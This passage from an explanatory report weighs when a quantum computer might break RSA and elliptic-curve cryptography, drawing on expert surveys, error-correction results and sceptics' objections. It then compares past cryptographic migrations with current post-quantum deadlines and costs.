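The second ratio makes the gap look smaller than it is, because any encoded qubit counts as a logical qubit, even one that fails after a few thousand operations. Gidney's design allows each logical qubit one failure in 10¹⁵ cycles. On Google's Willow chip, a leading demonstration of error correction, the logical qubit lasted just over twice as long as the best physical one.

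Companies publish roadmaps for closing the gap. In June 2025, IBM announced plans for a 2029 machine with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million gates, and a 2033 machine with 2,000 logical qubits that could run a billion. The first would be too small to attack a 256-bit elliptic curve. The second would be about large enough for that, but probably not for RSA-2048, because a single run of that attack takes about 700 million Toffoli gates, each built from several simpler gates. IBM wants customers and investors, so its target dates are better read as assuming that everything goes well.

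### What the experts expect

The most widely quoted forecast is Mosca and Piani's annual survey. In the seventh edition, published in March 2026, the estimated chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) within ten years was 28–49%. The survey question has stayed the same since 2019: how likely is it that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours?

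In the survey behind *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), experts choose from seven probability ranges of unequal width. The lowest is below 1% and the highest is above 99%, while "about 50%" covers 30% to 70%. The low headline figure averages the bottom of each chosen range, and the high one averages the top. An expert who chooses "about 50%" therefore counts as 30% in the low average and 70% in the high one.

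The interval of 28–49% therefore reflects the width of the answer ranges on the survey form, not the spread of expert opinion, which is far wider. Of the 26 respondents in the latest edition, seven put the ten-year chance at 5% or less and six put it above 70%.

*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) puts the high figure for ten years at 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. The high figure then rose to 34% in 2024 and 49% in the latest edition. Part of that rise is automatic, because the ten-year window moves forward every year. In the 2024 edition, the low figure was 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, an increase of about four points per year. If nobody on the panel had changed their mind, the low ten-year figure would have been about 23% a year later. It was 28%, so only about half of the increase could reflect new optimism.

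The surveys of 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances of a code-breaking quantum computer by the mid-2030s than those of the next two years did. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to tighter funding and a reassessment after the pandemic, and see the latest figures as a recovery that recent breakthroughs have strengthened.

The panel is small and has been shrinking. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2021* had nearly 50 respondents, and later editions had 40, 37, 32 and 26. The organisers invite people from a list of over 100 specialists, and participation is voluntary. People who work on quantum computers may be more hopeful about them than outsiders, though they also know the obstacles best. None of the latest respondents works in China, which many of them regard as the most likely challenger to North America.

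If one of the survey's 26 experts moves from "unlikely" (5–30%) to "about 50%", the high average rises by about 1.5 points, so a 15-point rise would take about ten such changes. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who reviewed the survey in April 2026, therefore overstated the problem when he argued that two or three people changing their answers could produce a headline. Changes in who answers are harder to rule out as a cause of shifts in the average. In 2024 Mosca and Piani checked for this by separately tracking the 14 people who had answered every edition, and found that their forecasts for a given calendar year were fairly consistent over time.

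Ivezic's other, more serious complaint is that the survey closed before the Pinnacle, Google and neutral-atom papers appeared, so its respondents were judging when someone could build a more demanding machine than current estimates require. The survey also asks only about RSA. David Shaw, chief analyst at the research firm GQI, calls the focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided" because elliptic curves have become the earlier target. The survey counts only machines that can factor an RSA-2048 key within 24 hours, but one that took three days or a month could still be used to forge software updates for every device that trusts that key. These features make the survey's figures too low for the danger that most organisations face, while the self-selection of the panel may make them too high.

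Other methods give a range of dates. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated past hardware progress in 2020 and reached somewhat later dates than the survey did. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* projects that the risk to RSA will pass 50% between 2029 and 2032. Its authors, who all have ties to a company selling quantum-resistant products, chose the growth rates, so those years reflect their assumptions about how fast hardware and AI will improve. Germany's federal cybersecurity office uses a 15-year horizon, which is closer to the survey, and thinks better error-correcting codes could shorten it to ten.

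### How much a falling estimate says about the date

Each resource estimate is an upper bound on the number of qubits needed, provided the hardware meets the estimate's assumptions. Fewer might be enough, so the 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits was never a safety margin. Organisations that treated it as one have lost most of that margin because estimates have fallen, without any change in the hardware.

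Reducing the number of qubits needed can bring the date much closer. Suppose the largest machine has 1,200 qubits and the number doubles every two years with no loss of quality. It would reach 20 million qubits in 28 years, 900,000 in 19 years and 100,000 in 13, so the two papers that lowered the estimate would have brought the date forward by 15 years. But this calculation treats all qubits as interchangeable, while the 100,000-qubit design needs connections between qubits that the other two don't. It also assumes a growth rate that isn't guaranteed. If the main obstacle is wiring, cooling or the speed of the decoder, needing fewer qubits helps much less.

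The requirement can't keep falling forever either. But Babbush and colleagues note that researchers have worked on factoring much longer than on elliptic curves, so the estimates for elliptic curves may have more room to fall. They also report that AI has begun to speed up the search for better error-correcting codes.

More physical qubits alone would be weak evidence that a CRQC is close. So would factoring a slightly larger toy number, because small cases can skip parts of the algorithm that a real attack needs. A machine that kept a hundred or more logical qubits working together through millions of Toffoli gates would be much stronger evidence, since that would test memory, computation and decoding at once. The designs that need fewer physical qubits have more specific milestones: long-range connections on a superconducting chip without extra errors, a fast decoder for QLDPC codes, and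 cat qubits that go hours, and later months, between bit flips.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test that would use every component of the RSA-2048 attack to solve a 512-bit discrete logarithm, a problem that ordinary computers can already handle. They estimate that this would take 208 logical qubits, about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Success would leave little doubt that the remaining work was mainly to scale up the machine. Google is not waiting for such a demonstration and aims to finish its migration by 2029.

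A government or a secretive company might pass these milestones without announcing them. Most of the 22 experts who gave Mosca and Piani an opinion on hidden research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

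## Could large quantum computers prove impossible to build?

The forecasts of a CRQC's arrival assume that one can be built. A few mathematicians and physicists think it can't. If they are right, Shor's algorithm will never threaten RSA or ECC. Most of them accept that the algorithm is mathematically sound but dispute whether engineers could achieve the conditions needed to run it. Those conditions are clearest in the threshold theorem, the main theoretical reason to expect that large quantum computers can work.

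### What the threshold theorem assumes

Researchers invented quantum error correction in 1995 and proved the threshold theorem the following year, according to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010). The theorem states that if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold, a machine can run a computation of any length with any desired reliability by using more qubits.

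In the surface code, the size of a patch is its distance, d, and a patch uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Roughly (d + 1)/2 errors must line up to corrupt the logical qubit, so its error rate is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold, a little under 1%. Raising the distance by two therefore cuts the logical error rate tenfold if p is a tenth of the threshold, but doubles it if p is twice the threshold.

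The exponent comes from multiplying the chances of separate errors. At one error per thousand operations, four particular qubits fail together about once in a trillion tries if their errors are independent. If one disturbance can hit all four, they may fail together once in a thousand tries, and a larger patch may not help. The theorem therefore also assumes that errors are local and at most weakly correlated. Later versions tolerate long-range correlations, but only if these weaken quickly as the number of affected qubits grows. All of this assumes that quantum mechanics holds for large, highly entangled systems.

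### Too many parameters, too many decimals

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov doubts that anyone could control a large quantum computer precisely enough. In *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014), he noted that a thousand qubits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, continuous parameters, far more than the number of protons in the universe. He made the same argument to engineers in *The Case Against Quantum Computing*, a 2018 article in IEEE Spectrum. *Revisiting the hopes for scalable quantum computation* (2012) raises a more technical objection, that the proof of the threshold theorem treats its assumptions as exact, for example that unwanted interactions between qubits are zero. Dyakonov argues that because no continuous quantity is exactly zero, the theorem should specify how closely a device must meet each assumption.

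Daniel J. Bernstein answered the first point on the cr.yp.to blog in *As expensive as a plane flight* (2025). A laptop that generates 1,000 random bits also has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, each with its own probability, yet it handles only 1,000 bits. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich rejects this kind of comparison in *On Quantum Computing*, because a randomised program follows one possibility at a time while a quantum computer must maintain all of them. That difference is real, but an operator doesn't have to adjust each parameter, because the controls act on one or two qubits at a time and error correction removes small mistakes before they build up. If a pulse turns a qubit 2 degrees too far, the next check will usually restore it, and will register a full flip only about once in 3,300 times.

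Dyakonov's question about precision was fair, but researchers had already published answers for many kinds of error. According to Bernstein, the surface code needs errors below about 0.1% to work well and fails at around 1%. Dyakonov's article originally said that nobody had ever discussed such questions, but he corrected it within days. In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson added that slow drift in the equipment is another source of noise, which error correction can handle if the drift is small. In the comments, the physicist John Preskill agreed with Dyakonov that theorists should do more to connect their assumptions to realistic noise.

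Leonid Levin, a founder of complexity theory, questions whether quantum mechanics is accurate enough for Shor's algorithm to work. In *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, Levin (2003) objected that the algorithm needs the equations to hold to hundreds of decimal places, while no physical law has ever held to much more than a dozen. For example, if 1,000 qubits are in an equal combination of all their states, each state has an amplitude (the number whose square gives its probability) of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Levin compared Shor's algorithm to a 1979 method by Adi Shamir that factors quickly if a computer can do arithmetic on numbers of any length in a single step. Cryptographers responded to Shamir's result by rejecting that model of computing and keeping RSA.

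The usual reply is that each amplitude doesn't have to be right to 150 places, because quantum mechanics is linear and a small overall error in the state stays small as the computation proceeds. But this reply relies on the equations that Levin doubts. His objection would be more useful with a prediction of where they fail, and a recent theory called Rational Quantum Mechanics supplies one. The theory, which a reader raised in the comments on Aaronson's *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* in July 2026, replaces the continuous range of quantum states with a discrete one. It implies that the exponential advantage of algorithms like Shor's will stop growing by 1,000 perfect qubits, slightly fewer than the 1,200 logical qubits in Google's smallest circuit for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve.

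### Kalai's two arguments about noise

The mathematician Gil Kalai accepts quantum mechanics but denies that noise is as harmless as the threshold theorem requires. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) revisits a proposal he first made in 2006. He conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, there is some probability that noise will scramble both at once, and that this probability is about as large as it would be if a gate had acted on the two directly.

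Engineers can test this by entangling two qubits that never interact directly. They use one gate to entangle qubit 1 with qubit 2 and another to entangle qubit 2 with qubit 3, then measure qubit 2, which leaves qubits 1 and 3 entangled. In the standard model, each gate scrambles its own pair with probability t, so noise scrambles both 1 and 3 only if both gates fail, which has probability t². If t is 0.5%, t² is 0.0025%. Kalai predicts a probability close to 0.5%, about 200 times as high.

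Correlated errors would be disastrous in a large error-correcting code. Kalai analyses a simple model in which any two qubits are hit together with probability t/3. The chance that a quarter of the code's qubits are hit in the same round is then at least about 0.22t, however large the code, or one in 900 if t is 0.5%. If errors were independent, that chance would shrink exponentially as the code grew.

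Kalai proposes no physical mechanism. He admits that he worked backwards by asking what kind of noise would defeat error correction, and he never thought the conjecture alone should change anyone's mind about quantum computers. Bernstein asks why the same correlated errors don't ruin Wi-Fi, which also relies on error correction. Kalai replies that the processes that create entanglement produce the correlated noise, so it doesn't affect ordinary computers. This reply doesn't explain why the effect should exist in quantum computers. In 2015 Kalai and Greg Kuperberg proved that error correction can withstand even noise that spreads from qubit to qubit. Kuperberg thought the proof answered Kalai's doubts, but Kalai did not.

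His second argument assumes only conventional noise and concerns today's noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) devices, which lack error correction. Kalai and Guy Kindler studied boson sampling, an experiment in which photons pass through a network of optical components and detectors record where they emerge. They found that a small, constant rate of noise destroys the complicated part of the output, leaving a result that an ordinary computer can approximate. Kalai thinks the same is true of NISQ devices generally. Good error correction needs even less noise than beating an ordinary computer does, so he concludes that engineers will achieve neither. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers*, Kalai (2019) predicted that near-term attempts at both would fail.

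### The Willow experiment and after

Google tested the error-correction half of that prediction on its Willow chip. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) compares surface-code patches of distance 3, 5 and 7. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. If the physical error rate had been above the threshold, the larger patches would have had higher logical error rates. The largest patch used 101 physical qubits and kept its information for 291 microseconds.

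Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per cycle. At this rate of improvement, reaching it would take a code distance of 81, or about 13,000 physical qubits for each logical one. That is nearly ten times as many as Gidney allows, so the physical qubits must improve too. The calculation also assumes that the error rate keeps halving, which Kalai disputes.

Google's own data give some reason for caution. Correlated errors made up an estimated 17% of the error budget on a similar chip, and the team expects them to matter more as other errors decline. To look for rare failures, the team ran a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error at a time, for 2 × 10¹⁰ cycles. Errors stopped falling at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle because roughly once an hour a burst hit about 30 neighbouring qubits. The team did not know the cause. On an earlier chip, bursts had come every ten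 seconds and set a limit of about 10⁻⁶. The team largely credits redesigned components for overcoming that limit. So at least one kind of correlated error was an engineering problem, though removing it exposed another kind.

Aaronson (2024), in *The Google Willow thing*, called Google's Willow result a real milestone but pointed out that Google had stored a single logical qubit without computing on it. Google told him it would not claim a true fault-tolerant qubit until operations between two logical qubits failed only about once in a million times.

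Kalai had not studied the Willow results when Google announced them, but he urged caution because he believed that the company's 2019 claim to have outperformed classical computers rested on flawed methods. In March 2026 he wrote that he would like to examine the Willow data too. His post, *Scott Aaronson’s View of my View About Quantum Computing*, also answers Aaronson's main evidence against correlated noise. Experiments by several groups have found that a circuit's accuracy falls as it should if errors are independent. For example, a thousand gates that are each 99.9% accurate should give a flawless run about 37% of the time. Kalai replies that this figure doesn't show whether the other 63% of runs contain one error or a hundred. He is right, but he still has no positive evidence that errors are correlated.

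Willow is a better test, because larger patches help only if most errors occur separately, but it doesn't settle the matter. Its two-qubit gates failed about 0.3% of the time, and if t is that high, Kalai's simple model implies a mass error at least once in about 1,500 rounds. Willow's best logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds, so mass errors could still be occurring at that rate. If logical errors kept falling in a code a few steps larger, with gates no better, that would start to rule the model out. Kalai also proposes a direct test on three or four qubits, but concedes that few experimenters are likely to think it worth their time.

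Hardware has continued to improve. Aaronson (2025) reported in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that several types of machine had two-qubit gates more than 99.9% accurate. By July 2026 he thought no known classical method could simulate the random circuits of about 100 qubits that Google and the company Quantinuum had run. The philosopher Amit Hagar disputes how much such demonstrations prove, because classical methods have caught up with many earlier ones, but he doesn't claim that error correction must fail. These results are strong evidence against Kalai's view that noise will stay too high, but weaker evidence against his conjecture about correlations. Aaronson accepts that only a working machine would bring certainty, though he thinks it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if large quantum computers proved impossible.

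### What the factoring records measure

The security engineer Peter Gutmann and the computer scientist Stephan Neuhaus argue that quantum computers have factored almost nothing so far, though they don't dispute any assumption of the threshold theorem. Their paper, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025), identifies three serious attempts with Shor's algorithm: 15 in 2001, 21 in 2012 and 35 in 2019, the last of which failed. The two successes used a "compiled" circuit, which the experimenters had simplified using the known answer, reducing the qubits needed from 8 and 10, respectively, to 2. Other researchers have shown that with the same trick, two qubits can "factor" a number of 20,000 digits.

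Larger records usually depend on specially chosen numbers. In 2024 a group announced that it had factored RSA-2048 numbers on a machine made by the company D-Wave, but the two primes in each number were only 2 or 6 apart, which makes the numbers easy to factor. For example, adding 1 to 35 gives 36, whose square root is 6, so the factors are 6 − 1 and 6 + 1. If the primes are 6 apart, adding 9 gives a square, and the factors are 3 below and 3 above its root. Gutmann and Neuhaus matched the earlier records for 15 and 21 with a dog that barked three times, since 3 is a factor of both. For the 2024 numbers, they wrote a program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and ran it on an emulator. It factored all ten of the published numbers, and would take about 16.5 seconds for each on the original machine.

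The joke is fair to the announcements, but it is little help in predicting when RSA will be broken. Bernstein compares the factoring record to a graph of the greatest height at which a spacecraft had landed, which would have stayed flat until the first Moon landing. A quantum computer can factor only tiny numbers until error correction works. Once error correction works well, the same design can scale to large numbers, so the record may jump from trivial numbers to RSA-1024 with little in between.

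Small numbers are also too easy to factor to be a useful test of a quantum computer. In *Falling with Style*, a joke paper from 2025, Gidney "factored" every odd composite number up to 255 using quantum circuits whose output was almost pure noise. A random number generator did equally well, because with numbers this small, the ordinary computer that checks the answers soon finds a lucky guess.

Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a stricter test: factor ten products of random 64-bit or 128-bit primes, with the factors unknown to the experimenters and no simplification beforehand. This would expose the tricks, but a machine would already need working error correction to pass, so the logical error rate is a much better early warning.

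### How sure would a sceptic have to be?

An organisation can take the sceptics seriously and still prepare. Take a company that holds the payment-card records described earlier, which have a roughly 50% chance of exposure if somebody eventually builds a CRQC. Suppose that migration costs $2 million, exposure would cost $100 million, and migrating would avert 80% of that loss. These three figures are invented.

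If q is the probability that a CRQC is impossible, migration saves an expected (1 − q) × 0.5 × $80 million, or $40 million × (1 − q). This exceeds the $2 million cost as long as q is below 95%, which means the overall chance of a CRQC arriving in time is above 2.5%.

The result depends heavily on the stakes. If exposure would cost only $5 million, migration would break even for someone certain that the machine is possible, and lose money for anyone with doubts. The company with $100 million at risk would be justified in not migrating only if it were nearly certain that the machine is impossible, and the sceptics' arguments don't yet support that much confidence. Levin, who regards quantum factoring as science fiction, wrote that the reasons it must fail "are by no means clear".

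## How long does it take to replace the world's cryptography?

Y, the time migration takes, is the only one of the three terms in Mosca's inequality that has a historical record. Since the 1990s, the computer industry has replaced several widely used algorithms. In the slowest cases, people were still allowed to use the old algorithm more than twenty years after its replacement was ready. In the quickest case, browser makers forced the whole web to change in under three years.

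### Four earlier replacements

| Old algorithm | First serious warning | Practical break | Replacement standard | Final removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (cipher) | 1977 | 1998 | AES, 2001 | 2005 for DES, end of 2023 for Triple DES |
| MD5 (hash function) | 1996 | 2004 | SHA-1, 1995; SHA-2, 2002 | 2014 for web certificates in Windows; still incomplete elsewhere |
| SHA-1 (hash function) | 2005 | 2017 | SHA-2, 2002 | 2017 in browsers, end of 2030 at NIST |
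| 1024-bit RSA | 2003 | None published before removal | Longer RSA keys, already available | End of 2013 at NIST, from 2014 in browsers |

The US government adopted DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key, in 1977. That year Diffie and Hellman calculated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a smaller machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. NIST had already begun a competition for a new cipher, and published the winner as AES in 2001. But banks had built DES into cash machines and payment terminals, and many of them moved to Triple DES, which runs DES three times and could often use the same equipment. NIST let federal agencies encrypt with Triple DES until the end of 2023, 22 years after it published AES.

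The slow replacement of MD5, a hash function, did more damage. Forgers can exploit a hash function by finding a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint, because a signature on one file is then valid for the other. Hans Dobbertin found a serious weakness in MD5 in 1996, and Xiaoyun Wang's team produced full collisions in 2004, but some certificate authorities kept signing with it. In 2008 researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to make two certificates with the same fingerprint. An authority signed the harmless one, and the researchers copied its signature onto the other. That second certificate would have let them issue a certificate for any website.

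Four years later, investigators discovered Flame, a spying program that spread through fake Windows updates. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to sign its code as Microsoft. Microsoft had banned MD5 from its new code in 2005, but one of its licensing services was still issuing certificates that used it. In 2024, researchers found a practical attack on RADIUS, a protocol that many networks use to log people in. The attack worked because RADIUS still relied on MD5.

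The first serious attack on SHA-1, in 2005, cut the work of finding a collision from 2⁸⁰ steps to 2⁶⁹. Nearly everyone still lacked the computing power for that, and most system owners waited to replace SHA-1. In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would phase out SHA-1 certificates, and in January 2017 the browser stopped accepting them. Researchers published the first real collision four weeks later. Other users were slower. In 2016 the payment company Worldpay had to ask for new SHA-1 certificates after the industry's cut-off because more than 10,000 of its card terminals could not handle anything newer. NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, 28 years after it published SHA-2.

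Replacing 1024-bit RSA should have been easy, because nobody had to adopt a new algorithm and most software could already use longer keys. NIST recommended in 2005 that agencies stop using it by the end of 2010, but then gave them three more years to continue at their own risk.

NIST published the main post-quantum standards in August 2024. If agencies took the eight years they needed to replace 1024-bit RSA, they would finish in 2032. If they took as long as they did to replace Triple DES, they would finish in 2046, or in 2052 if they took as long as they did for SHA-1. The two later dates overstate how long a determined organisation needs, because few people felt any urgency during much of those earlier transitions. They are a better guide to when the last users will stop using the old algorithms, which matters most for signatures.

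### Where the years go

An organisation must first find the cryptography it uses. It may have RSA in its website, its staff passes, a supplier's software and the chip in a pump, and the people who installed some of these may have left. Scanning a network reveals the algorithms in live connections but usually misses a key stored in a device's firmware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives organisations until 2028 to finish this search.

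Many owners then have to wait for somebody else. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's plan for retiring RSA and ECC, treats protocol standards, software libraries, hardware, certificate systems and applications as separate parts of the job. A website owner can't switch until most of these support the new algorithm. In spring 2026 the EFF pointed out that people running the popular NGINX web server on the Ubuntu operating system had only just received the settings they needed for post-quantum key exchange. NIST had published the standard about 20 months earlier.

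Older protocols can make replacement take longer. TLS 1.0 and 1.1, early versions of the protocol that secures web connections, used a fixed combination of the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 in the opening exchange. Nobody could remove them by changing a setting, so engineers had to write a new version, TLS 1.2, which lets the two sides choose their hash functions. It was published in 2008, but browser makers did not drop the older versions until 2020.

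A website's certificate carries the signature of an intermediate authority, whose own certificate carries the signature of a root that comes with the browser. To change the algorithm throughout this chain, an authority needs a new root, and browser makers must approve and distribute it. Devices that no longer get updates will never receive the new root.

A smaller change now under way gives an idea of the work involved. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). Hurst counted 340 authority certificates with such keys, belonging to eight of the 43 organisations that Chrome trusts to run certificate authorities (*Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, 2026). About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on those 340. Nearly all of the dependent certificates will expire before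 the deadline, so most website owners will get a suitable replacement at an ordinary renewal without noticing the change.

Certificate authorities have the harder task, and its difficulty depends on whether they already have another chain to issue from. DigiCert has 53 intermediate certificates on larger elliptic curves. Google Trust Services, which Hurst founded, has none because it chose P-256 for its smaller and faster signatures. Every major browser already supports the larger curves, but a move to post-quantum certificates also requires new software at both ends of a connection.

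Embedded devices take even longer to upgrade, because their owners may have to replace the hardware to change the algorithm. The EFF expects devices with hard-coded certificates to be among the last to change, as card terminals were in the move away from SHA-1. It also expects "trusted execution environments", protected areas of a processor that cloud companies use for private data, to miss a 2029 deadline because new hardware takes a long time to deploy.

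An organization with a budget and a complete list of its systems may still have nothing suitable to buy. US agencies need cryptographic products that have passed a government testing scheme called FIPS 140. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that often must meet Level 3 of the scheme. The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Timelines* reports that by early 2026 no manufacturer had completed a Level 3 validation under the current rules with post-quantum algorithms inside the tested part of the module. Buyers must wait for the test results, then go through their own procurement. Telephone companies and utilities may also have equipment they expected to keep for decades.

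In Bitcoin, by contrast, nobody has the authority to order a migration. BIP-361, a proposal from April 2026, sets out three phases and would freeze the coins of owners who fail to move them. The Quantum Insider found no consensus on the proposal.

### Harder than the earlier replacements, and easier

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. A typical web connection carries five signatures and two public keys. One signature comes from the server, two are on certificates, and two come from public logs that record new certificates. With P-256, each of the seven items takes 64 bytes, for a total of 448 bytes. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312, for a total of 14,724 bytes.

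That is 33 times as much data, and more than the roughly 14,600 bytes a server can usually send before waiting for a reply, so every new connection could become noticeably slower. Google and others are therefore redesigning web certificates as well as changing the algorithm. They are developing Merkle tree certificates, which reduce the number of signatures a browser has to download. DNS, which turns website names into network addresses, has an even tighter size limit. Operators try to keep signed answers below 1,232 bytes, about half the size of a single ML-DSA signature.

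Earlier migrations also left most of the surrounding cryptography alone. A bank that moved from DES to AES could keep its RSA certificates, and a certificate authority that replaced MD5 with SHA-2 could keep its RSA key. Now system owners have to replace both key exchange and signatures, on the web and in email, remote login, software updates, payment cards and passports. Most of these systems have their own standards committees and suppliers. The EFF considers the difference from earlier migrations one of scale, and expects some systems to be left behind.

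On the other hand, a few companies control far more of the internet than they did when MD5 failed. Chrome updates itself every few weeks, and Cloudflare can turn on a new key exchange for all its customers' websites at once. Certificates also expire sooner. Some issued in 2008 lasted five years or more, but a new web certificate can now last at most 200 days. Once a certificate authority has a post-quantum chain that browsers accept, it could therefore move most of its customers within a year. None of this helps the owner of a factory controller or a passport chip. Y may be three years for a website and thirty for a pump.

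### The comparison with Y2K

Y2K is the obvious precedent for such a broad repair. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments searched old code, replaced equipment and finished most of the work in time. The US federal government alone spent more than $8 billion.

The EFF compares replacing cryptography to fixing the Y2K bug but calls the comparison imperfect, because Y2K had no counterpart to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. A company that repaired its computers as late as December 1999 was safe.

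A bigger defect in the comparison is that everyone knew when the Y2K problem would strike. A manager who needed 18 months knew to start by the summer of 1998, and no finance director could justify a delay by saying the date was uncertain. Engineers could also rehearse by setting a computer's clock forward. Any failures that remained on 1 January 2000 were mostly visible, so people knew where to send repair teams.

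None of that holds for a CRQC. Its owner might keep it secret, so organisations that had failed to migrate might not learn of it for years. A finance director can postpone the work every year, and may be proved right each time until a CRQC arrives. Governments have responded by setting their own deadlines, which give managers something to plan against. But governments can move these deadlines, and cannot know whether they are early enough.

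### The deadlines move forward

In May 2022, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 10 set the first broad US target, which was to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. That September, the NSA published CNSA 2.0, a list of approved algorithms and dates for national security systems. New purchases for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027, so that part of the transition happens through ordinary replacement.

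In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14412 brought the date forward by four to five years for the most sensitive federal systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that agencies must use post-quantum key establishment in "high value assets" and "high impact systems" by the end of 2030, and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The White House budget office's memorandum M-26-15 also directs agencies to migrate their most sensitive systems first.

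NIST IR 8547, by Moody and colleagues, supports that order and sets a timetable for everything else. Under NIST's terms, agencies may use "deprecated" algorithms at their own risk but may not use "disallowed" ones. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker versions of the old algorithms, such as RSA-2048, after 2030. The final text of October 2026 deprecates RSA and ECC at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). The date for disallowing them is still 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). But on 4 December, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reported that NIST was considering a faster phase-out.

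| Who set the deadline | When | Scope | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, National Security Memorandum 10 | 2022 | As much quantum risk as feasible | 2035 |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | 2022 | National security systems | 2027 for new purchases, 2030 for software signing, 2033 for web, cloud and operating systems |
| UK | 2025 | Search, then high-priority systems, then everything | 2028, 2031, 2035 |
| EU | 2025 | High-risk uses, then medium-risk uses | 2030, 2035 |
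| US, Executive Order 14412 | June 2026 | Most sensitive federal systems | 2030 for key establishment, 2031 for signatures |
| NIST IR 8547 | October 2026 | RSA and ECC under NIST standards | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| Google | March 2026 | The whole company | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | December 2026 | The whole company | End of 2027 |

Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, follows official dates in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier ones. Finance ministries and central banks are allowing more time. Under the roadmap that the G7's cyber experts published for banks in January 2026, banks would migrate critical systems between 2030 and 2032 and test until 2034.

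Technology companies have generally set earlier dates than governments. Google announced its 2029 target on 25 March 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) noted estimates that a migration on this scale could take more than a decade. Cloudflare adopted the same target within weeks. Microsoft had planned to finish in 2033, but by October Coker listed it among the companies aiming for 2029. In August, Google's cloud division added a goal of dealing with the risk from recorded traffic by 2027, according to Mascellino's *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* (2026).

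In December 2026 the NSA urged faster migration because of new findings about cryptography already in use (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight companies supported the agency the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which asked organisations to migrate "as soon as possible" but gave no year. Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts* (Irei, 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had also brought their deadlines forward. Google seems to have done so only in part, because its 4 December advice to business customers, *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), still gave 2029 as the company's deadline and acknowledged that a complete migration may take years.

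These dates would be ambitious by past standards. The executive order leaves a little over six years between the publication of the standards and the deadline for key establishment, less time than agencies took to abandon 1024-bit RSA. But the order covers only part of their equipment, so they may well meet the deadline. Replacing everything by 2035 would take eleven years, half the time between AES and the end of Triple DES. NIST wrote that the 2030 and 2031 deadlines "leave little margin". Earlier deadlines may persuade managers to begin sooner and manufacturers to build the products, but they don't shorten the queue at the testing laboratories.

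### The bill and the progress so far

In July 2024, the US Office of the National Cyber Director estimated the cost at $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars for 2025 to 2035, but acknowledged that the estimate was very uncertain. Over eleven years, that averages about $650 million a year, less than 1% of the roughly $75 billion that civilian agencies spend on information technology annually.

The actual cost will probably be higher. The estimate excludes national security systems, and it relies on inventories that agencies had only begun to compile, so it omits any systems they had overlooked. It also assumes that agencies have until 2035. An agency that must finish its most sensitive systems by 2030 may have to replace equipment before it wears out. For comparison, the government spent $8 billion on Y2K, or about $15 billion in 2024 dollars, though that included the armed forces.

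Progress has been very uneven. Cloudflare reported in April 2026 that post-quantum encryption protected over 65% of the human traffic on its network, and by December the share of human connections had reached 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The EFF's figure is lower, at no more than about four in ten websites. Cloudflare counts connections to its own network, where it controls one end and a few browser makers control most of the other, while the EFF counts sites, including many that few people visit.

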